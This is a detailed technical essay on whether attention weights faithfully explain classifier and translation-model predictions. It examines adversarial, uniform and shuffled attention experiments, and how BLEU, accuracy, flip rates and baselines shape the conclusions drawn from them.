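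The scale of the score also makes it easier to find an adversary. If the original prediction is 0.01, every prediction from 0 to 0.02 lies within the tolerance. An intervention could make the model far more certain that the review is negative, or double the odds that it is positive, and still count as having no effect. Doubling the odds from 0.5 would move the prediction to 0.67, far outside the tolerance. A test based on log-odds would have treated both doublings alike, and would probably have found fewer adversaries for confident predictions.

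### Attention that a model could have learned

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found. For Wiegreffe and Pinter this was a serious fault. The layers of a model learn together, they argued, so detaching the weights from the layer that computes them damages the thing under test. They trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words, with the loss

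$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

TVD is the total variation distance between the predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. A larger $\lambda$ favors differences in attention more strongly.

A model can make similar predictions to another with different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their attention weights was 0.405. (F1 combines the share of texts marked positive that really are positive with the share of positive texts that the model finds.) But Jain and Wallace's experiment, which searched separately for each text, had found larger differences in attention with smaller changes in predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded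 that attention can be manipulated, but less than that experiment had suggested.

They then checked whether the new attention was useful outside its own model. They trained a simple network that processes one word at a time and forced it to combine the words using weights taken from an LSTM. The table shows the results for $\lambda = 0.001$. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews, and the anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases in hospital records.

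| Dataset | F1, original LSTM | F1, LSTM trained to differ | TVD of predictions | JSD of attention | F1, simple network with original weights | F1, simple network with differing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

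On IMDB, the model trained to attend differently matches the original's F1, and its predictions are nearly the same. But the simple network scores lower with that model's attention weights than with equal weights for every word (0.863). With the original model's weights, it scores higher than with the weights it learned itself (0.888). Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter that adversarial attention does not.

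That is a fair conclusion about the task, but it doesn't settle whether the attention is faithful. The loss rewards the second model for attending to words that the original ignored, so those words are naturally poor guides on their own. Yet the second LSTM classified reviews as well as the original while attending to those words. Its recurrent encoder had presumably carried the useful information to their positions, much as in Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers. If an LSTM can do that, its attention may not show which input words it used.

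Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies without an adversary, by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. Attention on SST stayed quite similar across the models. On records without diabetes it varied widely, which made the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found in those records less impressive. Variation between models doesn't make any one model's attention unfaithful, though, because each may rely on different words. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a related result for rankings of input features. When features are interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable when the model is retrained.

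### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Jain and Wallace's experiments with altered attention matter only if an explanation has to rule out other explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter denied that it does, writing that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation." Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "boring", and either word would be enough for a negative verdict. If one heatmap highlights "awful" and another highlights "boring", each gives a sufficient reason for the verdict, and neither makes the other false.

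Jain and Wallace anticipated this case. They thought a model should highlight all plausible explanations, but accepted that one sufficient explanation might reasonably satisfy someone else. But in one of their stronger examples, the prediction stayed the same when attention moved to "was", which nobody would give as a reason for disliking a film. The vector for "was" may well have contained information about "waste", but a reader can't tell that from the heatmap.

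How unique an explanation must be depends on its purpose. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the demand for uniqueness when the goal is to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. They wrote that if a model can produce the same prediction with several very different sets of attention weights, analysing attention doesn't provide that understanding. They rejected the demand when the goal is a plausible rationale, and said that judging plausibility would need human evaluation.

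Their own experiment, however, involves training a second model, which changes the encoder as well as the attention. A success therefore shows that some other model could reach the same predictions by attending elsewhere, not that the original model would have done so. Substituting weights in the original model does test that model, but with weights it might never produce, so neither experiment fully replaces the other.

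*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites the reply about "an explanation" to support showing attention over the sentences of a legal case. The study also removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the prediction changes. This check is sensible because the reply only answers one objection to attention and provides no evidence of faithfulness.

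### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention identified which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered to the model's prediction. This is an easier test to pass than identifying the important input words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others to sum to one, and reran the last part of the model. Their tasks had five labels (Amazon and Yelp ratings) or ten (IMDB ratings and Yahoo question topics).

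Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the highest weight with the effect of removing a random one. Measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new predictions, the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect. But the difference was often close to zero, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4. The two removals differed even less when measured by decision flips, in which the most probable label changes. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the label for 84% to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggested that the evidence is often spread across a text. For example, several sentences could each show that a question was about sport.

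The next test removed attention weights one at a time, from the highest ranked down, until the model's label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradient did better. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking changed the label sooner outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In some recurrent models, the label often didn't change until nearly all the weights were gone. In models with no encoder to mix information between words, the label changed much earlier, and attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

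The test favours gradients because the gradient ranking reflects whether a vector helps or hurts the label that the experimenter is trying to overturn. Attention weights have no sign, so they can't show this difference. If the most heavily weighted word counts against the predicted label, removing it makes the prediction less likely to change, even though the word may be highly influential. Serrano and Smith recognised that attention might do better if importance were defined to include influence towards any label.

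Transformers have the same problem. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares the word rankings that explanation methods give for different labels of the same text. For raw attention and rollout, which combines attention across layers, Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings was close to 1. This means each method ranked the words in a review in almost the same order whether it was explaining a positive label or a negative one.

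A flip rate should also be compared with the highest possible rate. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, tested a small, unconventional transformer on natural language inference, a task with three labels. Removing the word that their explanation method ranked first changed the answer for 44% of sentence pairs. For 47% of the pairs, no deletion of a single word changed the answer, so the highest possible rate was 53%, and 44% is a better result than it first appears. The low flip rates for single weights in 2019 are hard to judge without a similar figure.

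Many researchers studying transformers have moved from removing individual attention weights to disabling whole attention heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this shift to the dispute. They credit Serrano and Smith with finding the weak correlation between attention and gradients, but that was Jain and Wallace's result. Serrano and Smith used gradients as an alternative way to order the weights for removal.

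### Does the task need attention at all?

If a model does equally well without learned attention, finding unusual attention weights that leave its predictions unchanged proves little. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the models needed learned attention by training versions that weighted all words equally. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped the last two datasets from their later experiments.

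Training a model with equal attention weights tests the dataset more than it tests any trained model. The model learns to classify without selecting words, while a model that has learned attention may still depend on it. Like token accuracy, F1 can also hide differences between the two models' predictions if they make different mistakes in similar numbers.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, ran a similar comparison with transformers. They fixed the attention at random values that did not depend on the input and trained the rest of the model. On Yelp reviews with two labels, the random-attention model reached 92.56% accuracy, slightly above the 90.55% of a standard transformer. On a task that required finding a key in a list and returning its paired value, it reached 11%, compared with 100% for the standard model. It was also clearly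 worse at predicting the next word of ordinary text. Sentiment classification, the setting for much of the 2019 dispute, is one of the tasks where learned attention matters least.

### From two labels to 50,000 words

The classifier experiments used several scores, and each can miss a different kind of change.

| Experiment | Score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or adversarial attention (Jain and Wallace) | Total variation distance | Large changes in the odds when a prediction is near 0 or 1 |
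| Weights set to zero (Serrano and Smith) | Mainly decision flips | Any change that leaves the same label on top |
| Equal weights (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | F1 | Different mistakes in similar numbers |

The meaning of a decision flip changes most when the output is a word instead of a label. A classifier that gives one of two labels a probability of 0.99 will not change its decision until 0.49 of the probability has moved to the other label. A translation model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words might give "accessible" 0.30 and "available" 0.28, so moving little more than 0.01 from one to the other changes the output. Under Jain and Wallace's tolerance, a shift of 0.01 counts as no change. Not every choice in translation is this close, since the second half of a split word is often nearly certain, but flips will usually be easier to cause than in a two-label task. Serrano and Smith warned that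 in translation "almost anything might flip the decision", so a flip there is weaker evidence that whatever the experimenter removed was important.

A large vocabulary also makes it harder to find an exact substitute for the original attention. A 20-word source sentence has 19 weights that can vary freely. To leave the whole distribution over 50,000 words unchanged, new weights would generally have to reproduce the original context vector, which may contain hundreds of numbers, whereas in a two-label classifier they had to reproduce only one number. There are signs of this difference in Jain and Wallace's results. They raised their tolerance to 0.05 for question answering because it had more possible answers, and Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling attention was less likely to preserve the answers to questions about news articles.

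Accuracy in choosing among a few options can hide differences that appear across a whole vocabulary. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) tests language models with simplified attention. One model with simplified attention in every layer had a perplexity of 79.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 38.1 for the standard model. (Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next.) Yet the two had comparable accuracy on tasks where they chose among a few answers.

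Even so, altering attention may not change a model's choice of words. A translation decoder also has its own state, which may be enough to predict the next word when the attention is wrong. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased several language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%, with no overall effect on GPT-2 or the one-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. But the intervention was mild. In LLaMA, for example, the average weight on such a token five places back rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139, a far smaller change than moving nearly all the attention to another word. Jain and Wallace left translation for future work, partly because they thought people cared more about explanations of classifiers.

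## The same models scored by accuracy and by BLEU

Besides their classifiers, Pruthi and colleagues trained small sequence-to-sequence models on one translation task, scored by BLEU, and three synthetic tasks, scored by token accuracy. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the work for a reproducibility challenge. They obtained the original team's unpublished accuracy figures for translation and printed them next to their own, so the same translation models have both BLEU and accuracy scores, from two sets of runs.

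### Four tasks and three kinds of attention

The models are recurrent, like most of those in the 2019 dispute. A bidirectional GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) encodes the input, and a second GRU generates the output, using dot-product attention over the input at every step. The decoder starts from a transformed copy of the encoder's final state, so it has a summary of the whole input before it uses attention.

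The synthetic tasks come from *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015), which studied how well recurrent networks learn to reorder symbols. Copying repeats the input, reversal outputs it backwards, and bigram flipping swaps the two tokens in each successive pair, so "a b c d" becomes "b a d c". These tasks are useful for studying attention because the rule determines exactly which input token is responsible for each output token. Pruthi and colleagues used random sequences of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with 100,000 sequences for training and another 100,000 for testing. The translation task was English to German on Multi30K, a collection of image descriptions with about 29,000 training pairs and 1,000 test sentences.

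On each task, the researchers compared learned attention with two alternatives. Uniform attention gives every input token the same weight, so the context vector is the same average at every output step. With no attention, the decoder uses only a single encoder state. They trained a separate model for each condition and averaged the scores over five runs with different random seeds.

### Percentage losses and the no-attention baseline

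The translation scores were as follows.

| Attention | BLEU, original | BLEU, replication | Token accuracy, original | Token accuracy, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24.42 | 24.89 | 36.99% | 36.75% |
| Uniform | 18.49 | 18.37 | 32.31% | 31.76% |
| None | 14.89 | 15.88 | 29.73% | 30.36% |

In the original runs, replacing learned attention with uniform attention lowers the BLEU score by 24% but token accuracy by only 13%. Learned attention might therefore seem nearly twice as important when measured by BLEU as when measured by accuracy.

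Much of this difference comes from BLEU's use of runs of up to four tokens. If each output token had an independent chance $p$ of matching the reference, a run of $n$ tokens would match with a probability of about $p^n$, and the geometric mean of the four precisions would be

$$(p \cdot p^2 \cdot p^3 \cdot p^4)^{1/4} = p^{2.5}.$$

A 10% fall in $p$ would then lower BLEU by about 23%. This estimate is rough, because real errors aren't independent and token accuracy also requires each word to be in the right position. But it suggests that BLEU will usually show the larger percentage loss, whatever the intervention.

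A percentage loss also treats zero as the bottom of the scale, and none of these models comes near zero. Even without attention, the model keeps 61% of its BLEU and 80% of its accuracy. A more informative question is how much of the benefit of learned attention disappears when the weights are uniform:

$$\text{share of the gap lost} = \frac{S_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{uniform}}}{S_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{none}}}.$$

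For BLEU this is 5.93/9.53, or 62%. For accuracy it is 4.68/7.26, or 64%. The apparent conflict between the scores has almost gone.

It goes because, for these three models, accuracy is close to a straight-line function of BLEU. If $A = a + bB$, where $A$ is accuracy and $B$ is BLEU, then

$$\frac{A_{\text{learned}} - A_{\text{uniform}}}{A_{\text{learned}} - A_{\text{none}}} = \frac{b\,(B_{\text{learned}} - B_{\text{uniform}})}{b\,(B_{\text{learned}} - B_{\text{none}})},$$

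and both $a$ and $b$ cancel. In a percentage loss, $a$ stays in the denominator and makes the loss look smaller. The line through the learned and no-attention models predicts an accuracy of 32.47% for the uniform model, and the actual figure is 32.31%. Extended down to a BLEU of zero, the same line gives an accuracy of about 18%. Real outputs might not follow it that far, but token accuracy evidently gives a fair amount of credit to poor translations.

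The 62% and 64% figures don't independently confirm each other, since both scores compare the same outputs with the same references. In the replication, the shares are 72% for BLEU and 78% for accuracy, so after rescaling, the result depends more on which team ran the experiment than on which score it used. Habacker and colleagues scored their translations with two BLEU programs, and the results agreed to two decimal places.

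Preservation rate would need a baseline of its own here, because two ordinary models with different seeds would also word some sentences differently.

### Baselines in other tests

Comparisons between tasks need a baseline even more. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared recurrent models trained with learned and with uniform attention on a range of tasks. It reported that uniform attention lowered scores by an average of 49.5% on tasks with a pair of input texts, such as natural language inference, and by 51.2% on translation. These similar percentages are hard to compare because accuracy has a chance level and BLEU has no equivalent. On SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, which is about what guessing would give. That is a relative loss of 55%, but a loss of nearly all the accuracy above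 chance. On Multi30K, BLEU fell by 10.4 points from 31.3, or 33%. Without a no-attention model, it is hard to say whether that is a large part of what attention contributed.

Vashishth and colleagues also tested a model trained with learned attention by making its attention weights uniform at test time. It lost 29.4 of its 31.3 points because it had not adapted to uniform weights. Pruthi and colleagues' uniform-attention models, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, had adapted during training, so their much smaller drops in score don't show how heavily a model with learned attention depends on its weights.

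Researchers who study circuits (small sets of components that supposedly carry out a language model's task) now often build a baseline into their definition of faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component disabled. They preferred this to a simple difference because it gives the values 0 and 1 a meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) use the same form. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), by contrast, defines faithfulness as a percentage of the full model's performance, with no baseline subtracted.

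Using a baseline can change the conclusion. Relative to the no-attention model, the uniform-attention translator recovers 38% of the learned model's advantage by BLEU and 36% by accuracy. Without a baseline, it keeps 76% of the learned model's BLEU and 87% of its accuracy, which makes it seem a much better imitation. The comparison with circuit research is loose because circuit researchers disable parts of one trained model, whereas Pruthi and colleagues trained a separate model without attention.

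Recent work on fixed attention in language models uses controls for a similar purpose. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained models halfway, then replaced the weights in a quarter of each model's heads with fixed patterns that ignore the input. Perplexity rose by only 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters and by 0.51% in one with a billion, so the weights in those heads hardly needed to respond to the input. Two controls showed that the heads were still doing something. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model, and removing the chosen heads gave a higher perplexity than fixing them, for the same amount of training data.

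### Was performance preserved?

Pruthi and colleagues also trained models to keep attention off the input words most relevant to each output word. They described the result as "preserving original performance". On translation, the stronger version of this training gave a BLEU score of 20.66 and an accuracy of 33.82%.

Whether that counts as preserved depends partly on the metric. Accuracy is about three points (9%) lower than with ordinary attention, which a generous reader might accept, but BLEU is 15% lower. By either metric, the model loses roughly two-fifths of the benefit of learned attention over no attention (39% by BLEU, 44% by accuracy). The drop of 3.76 BLEU is also larger than the 3.0-point difference that Lavie and colleagues estimated human raters would have a good chance of noticing. Pruthi and colleagues selected classifiers with accuracy within 2% of the original, a standard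 this translation model would miss by either metric.

It would be fairer to say that the stronger version partly preserved performance. It did better than uniform attention or no attention, but a milder version came much closer to the original. Habacker and colleagues found nearly the same scores in their replication, 21.07 and 33.68%, and took this as support for the claim that performance had not suffered significantly. Their figures confirm the original measurement, including the loss in performance.

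The loss is also hard to interpret because "relevant words" means something different in translation than in the synthetic tasks. In the synthetic tasks, the rule identifies the relevant token, and ordinary attention puts 94% to 99% of its weight there. In translation, the researchers used Fast Align, an automatic word aligner, to identify the relevant words. Ordinary attention gave those words only 20.7% of the weight in the original runs and 24.5% in the replication, compared with 6% under uniform attention. The rest of the weight was already on other words, which the model could still attend to. The fall of 3.76 BLEU is therefore a poor estimate of what the model would lose if it couldn't attend to the words that help it translate.

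It is also somewhat unclear what the no-attention baseline measures. In preliminary experiments, Pruthi and colleagues switched off attention at test time in models trained to avoid the relevant words, and a few of these models still beat the no-attention model. They suggested that attention may help a model learn even if the model doesn't use it afterwards. If so, part of the gap between learned attention and no attention comes from better training, and rescaling by that gap overstates the contribution of the attention weights.

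### Scores near 100%

Scores can differ much less on the synthetic tasks. The table gives the average token accuracy and standard deviation over five runs.

| Task | Attention | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram flipping | Learned | 100.0 ± 0.00 | 100.0 ± 0.00 |
| | Uniform | 97.8 ± 0.27 | 95.1 ± 1.90 |
| | None | 96.4 ± 0.94 | 96.4 ± 0.95 |
| Copying | Learned | 99.9 ± 0.004 | 100.0 ± 0.00 |
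| | Uniform | 93.8 ± 2.52 | 79.3 ± 4.20 |
| | None | 84.1 ± 2.91 | 87.3 ± 6.40 |
| Reversal | Learned | 100.0 ± 0.00 | 100.0 ± 0.00 |
| | Uniform | 88.1 ± 3.80 | 80.8 ± 3.40 |
| | None | 84.1 ± 6.00 | 87.2 ± 3.40 |

On bigram flipping, a model with no attention still gets 96.4% of tokens right. One vector could in principle hold the whole sequence, because 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 amount to about 319 bits of information and the decoder's state consists of 512 numbers. If the no-attention model is the worst case, changing the attention can lower accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the original runs, uniform attention loses 61% of the gap between normal attention and no attention on bigram flipping, almost exactly the share it loses on translation, even though a two-point drop in accuracy looks negligible next to a 24% fall in BLEU.

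If errors were independent, scoring whole sequences instead of single tokens would widen the learned model's lead from a few points to at least 50. On 32-token sequences, the no-attention model would get $0.964^{32} \approx 31\%$ entirely right, the uniform model 49%, and the learned model all of them.

Errors in these tasks are probably not independent, though. Grefenstette and colleagues measured both the share of sequences that were entirely correct and the average share of each sequence that was correct before the first mistake. On bigram flipping, a two-layer LSTM without attention scored 54% on the first measure and 93% on the second, for sequences of the lengths it had trained on. They attributed this to trouble with the last two symbols, as the network had apparently learned to flip pairs but not when to stop.

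The share of perfect outputs depends heavily on how errors cluster. At 96.4% accuracy per token, a 32-token sequence contains 1.15 errors on average. If the errors always came in pairs at the end of a sequence, about 42% of sequences would be perfect. If they were spread as evenly as possible, none would be perfect. If they all fell in a few completely wrong sequences, 96.4% would be perfect. All three cases have the same token accuracy, so the 31% is an illustration of the ceiling, not an estimate of what the model did.

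A harder test can also reveal differences between models that score near 100% on an easier one. Pruthi and colleagues tested their models on sequences of the same lengths as in training. When Grefenstette and colleagues moved from sequences of 8 to 64 symbols to sequences of 65 to 128, their best plain LSTM for copying fell from 98% of sequences entirely right to 1%. Transformers show the same effect. In one memorisation test by Dong and colleagues, a standard model and one with fixed random attention both scored 100%. In another setting, which they chose so that accuracy would not saturate, the standard model still scored 100% but the random-attention model scored 67%. On their retrieval task, the gap between the two models widened as the list of keys and values grew longer. A tie at 100% is therefore weak evidence about whether attention matters, because the test may have been too easy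 to separate the models.

### When uniform attention does worse than none

Uniform attention beats no attention on all three synthetic tasks in the original runs but loses on all three in the replication. On copying, it leads by 9.7 points in the original and trails by 8.0 in the replication.

Variation between seeds doesn't easily explain this. With five runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference on copying is about 1.7 points in the original and 3.4 in the replication. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors, and they go in opposite directions. The evidence on reversal is weaker, because the original lead of 4.0 points has a standard error of 3.2 and could be chance, while the replication's deficit of 6.4 has a standard error of 2.2. On bigram flipping, the result that could be chance is the replication's, a deficit of 1.3 points with a standard error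 of about 1.

Habacker and colleagues reused the original seeds, but they reorganised the code and ported it to another software framework. A seed reproduces a run only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order and does the same calculations with them, so even small changes to the code could have produced different runs. However, the average for uniform attention on copying fell from 93.8% to 79.3%, which looks more like a systematic difference in training than chance. Habacker and colleagues noted the discrepancy in these baselines without identifying a cause.

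The rescaling also fails in the replication, because uniform attention scores below no attention on both copying and reversal. Uniform attention loses 163% of the gap on copying and 150% on reversal, compared with 39% and 75% in the original runs. Shares above 100% are arithmetically correct, but they can't be read as fractions of attention's contribution. The translation results are more consistent. Uniform attention beats no attention in both sets of runs by both accuracy and BLEU, and most of the standard deviations are around one point.

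The standard deviations for learned attention on the synthetic tasks, which are at or near zero, may overstate its stability, because a score already at 100% cannot go higher. Averages can also hide instability. On copying, the strongly trained model that kept attention off the relevant tokens averaged 92.9% in the original (standard deviation 10.5) and 99.9% in the replication (standard deviation 0.005). Since no run can exceed 100%, at least one of the original runs must have scored well below the average.

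*First Passage Attention* (2026) avoids averaging by reporting how many of 15 seeds succeeded. In exploratory runs on six published tasks, a transformer variant called Selective Attention succeeded with 1 seed on one task, 3 on another and all 15 on each of the other four. This count shows when a model either learns a task or fails, but it depends on the threshold the researchers choose for success.

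## Testing attention one output word at a time

Comparing separately trained models can show how much a task benefits from attention, but not whether a model's heatmap explains a particular word in its output. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) tested this more directly by changing a trained translation model's attention weights at a single output step and checking whether the model still produced the same word.

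Their opening example is the German sentence "und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen". When the model writes "accessible", most of its attention is on "verfügbar" ("available"). The researchers took all the attention off "verfügbar" and put most of it on "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still wrote "accessible". They argued that if two contradictory heatmaps can lead to the same word, neither can justify it. The output may have stayed the same partly because the two German words are neighbours, so the vector for "alle" probably carries some information about "verfügbar".

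### Changing one step and leaving the rest alone

The model is an LSTM encoder and decoder trained on German and English. At step $t$ it picks the most probable word under

$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) = \text{softmax}\big(g(s_t, c_t)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the decoder's state, $c_t$ is the context vector and $g$ is the last part of the network. The state depends on earlier words and earlier context vectors, but not on the current attention weights. Moradi and colleagues could therefore swap in counterfactual attention, recompute only $c_t$ and the prediction, and compare the new top word with the old one. They then restored the original weights before going on to the next step, so that no change carried over.

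They replaced the attention weights in three ways. The first shuffles the weights at random, as Jain and Wallace had done with classifiers, but a different source word must end up with the most attention. The second gives every source token the same weight, and the third removes the largest weight and rescales the rest. An output word counts as preserved if at least one of the three replacements leaves it unchanged. Untested weights might preserve more words, so the researchers treat their preservation rates as lower bounds.

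They also tried some changes that don't contradict the original heatmap, such as keeping only the largest weight. The table gives the share of words that each change preserved. The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by their shares of the output (68% function words and 32% content words).

| Weights at the altered step | Function words | Content words | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
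| Shuffled | 33% | 6% | 24% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% | 40% |
| Largest removed | 52% | 15% | 40% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% | 53% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% | 6% |
| Largest only | 71% | 83% | 75% |
| Largest kept, rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% | 86% |

### What the pooled rate hides

Function words make up 68% of the output and, by coincidence, 68% of them survive at least one replacement. The pooled rate of 53% describes neither group and depends on the mix of words. If half the output had been content words, the same group rates would have given a pooled rate of 45%, with no difference in how the model used its attention. Comparing pooled rates across languages is therefore risky, since some languages use far fewer articles and prepositions than English.

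Pooling all tokens also hides a difference between two replacements. Making the attention weights uniform and removing the largest weight both preserve 40% of all tokens, but removing the largest weight preserves more content words.

For content words, the results are fairly favourable to attention. Removing the largest weight leaves only 15% of them unchanged, while keeping only the largest weight leaves 83% unchanged. The source position with the most attention is therefore usually both necessary and sufficient to produce the word. Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions, but their figures support that conclusion much better for function words than for content words.

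Rates also vary a lot within each group. The end-of-sentence marker, which they count as a function word, survived in 94% of cases (6,364 of 6,748), while "this" survived in only 42%. They suggest that the decoder relies little on attention to end a sentence because it has units that track length, as earlier research had found. The heatmap is therefore a poor place to look for the reason a translation breaks off too early. Leaving out the end marker, commas and full stops lowers the rate for function words only to about 64%, so punctuation doesn't explain the result.

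Among content words, "bit" was preserved in 88% of cases and "course" in 87%, presumably because they often complete "a little bit" and "of course". The 20 content words preserved most often make up about an eighth of all content tokens but a third of those preserved. About 16% of the remaining content tokens were preserved.

### Why BLEU cannot measure this effect

The researchers undo each change before the next step, so the test does not alter the translation. BLEU scores a finished translation, and the only one available is the original, so the score would stay the same. An experimenter could join the altered predictions and score the result, but the model never produced that text as a translation.

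BLEU can be used if the attention weights are altered at every step, but that is a different test. When Vashishth and colleagues used uniform weights throughout translation, their recurrent models lost nearly all of their BLEU score. Shuffling the weights lowered scores by as much. In a model with the same general kind of attention as Moradi and colleagues', shuffling reduced BLEU from 31.5 to 1.4.

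That near-total loss of BLEU is compatible with Moradi and colleagues' preservation rates. BLEU varies roughly with the 2.5th power of the chance that a token matches. If each token has an independent 40% chance of staying the same under uniform weights, about 10% of the score should remain, or 3.2 points out of 31.5. Feeding wrong words back into the decoder should lower it further. The estimate is crude because the two experiments used different data and whether one word changes is not independent of whether others do. Still, it shows how a model can lose almost all its BLEU under an intervention that leaves 40% of words unchanged when applied to one step at a time.

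### Training a model to fail without its attention

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned the three replacements into a score:

$$F = \frac{\text{tokens that change under every replacement}}{\text{all output tokens}}.$$

This is one minus the 2019 preservation rate. An ordinary German–English model scored 32% on function words and 76% on content words, close to the 32% and 79% that the earlier rates imply. Unlike the 2019 test, this one repeated the shuffle several times until the word changed, and the extra attempts make it easier to pass.

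They then trained models to score higher. The score itself counts changed words and has no useful gradient, so they used the log-probability of the model's original word under altered attention:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(\hat y \mid x, c').$$

Here $y$ is the reference translation, $\hat y$ is the word the model chose with its own attention, and $c'$ is the context vector built from the replacement weights. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, so the first term rewards good translation and the second rewards the model for abandoning its original word when the attention changes. The full version adds up the second term for all three replacements, counting most heavily the one that removes the largest attention weight. Models learned poorly when trained with this loss from the start, so the researchers trained them normally first and then switched. They also capped the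 reward at 2.5 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 8% for the original word, because lowering it further served no purpose.

The Czech–English scores were as follows.

| Extra training against | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Largest weight removed | 86% | 74% |
| Uniform weights | 83% | 54% |
| Shuffled weights | 83% | 71% |
| All three | 89% | 82% |

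On German–English, training against all three raised the score for content words from 76% to 89% and for function words from 32% to 86%. If function words make up 68% of the output, as they did on the same test data in 2019, the pooled score rises from 46% to 87%, with function words accounting for about nine-tenths of the increase. A reader who saw only the pooled score might well think the heatmaps had become much better for content words like "accessible", where the improvement was 13 points.

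In this experiment, the researchers used BLEU to narrow the choice of models. For each kind of training, they considered only the versions that scored within 0.5 BLEU of the best on validation data, then chose the one with the highest faithfulness score. In a separate comparison, which averaged three models for each condition, training against all three replacements raised BLEU from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech–English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German–English. These gains are statistically significant and show that the extra training did not damage translation, but by Lavie and colleagues' estimate they are probably too small for readers to notice.

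In German–English, the size of the change varied by part of speech. The score rose from 13% to 63% for particles, from 19% to 70% for punctuation, and from 63% to 87% for nouns. For numbers it rose only from 84% to 86%, since a decoder can hardly guess a number without the source. Verbs started at only 47%, probably because they include "is", "have" and "do", which are also on the list of function words. The breakdown is not entirely consistent with the other results, because every part of speech except numbers started below 70%, while content words as a whole started at 76%.

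The extra training made the decoder depend more on its attention, and some examples, which the researchers picked to illustrate the improvement, suggest that the higher score does reflect a more faithful heatmap. The ordinary model translated a phrase ending "im norden" ("in the north") as "hundreds of miles away from north america", and altering its attention had no effect on the output. The retrained model wrote "away from north". The ordinary model's decoder had apparently continued a familiar English phrase instead of translating, and a heatmap with its weight on "norden" would have hidden this.

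The scores are weaker evidence, because the model was trained on the same three replacements used to test it. A model could pass by learning to break down whenever its context vector looks abnormal, without its normal weights explaining its output any better. The models trained against a single replacement give some idea of how well the training carries over to the others, and the results are mixed. Training against shuffled weights raised the Czech–English score for function words under uniform weights from 48% to 97%. Training against uniform weights, however, raised the score under removal of the largest weight only from 46% to 56%, and it did not change the removal score for German–English content words.

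The training also produces a different model, and a high score for that model doesn't make the original's heatmaps more faithful. Someone who needs to explain a system already in use therefore benefits only if they replace it with the retrained model.

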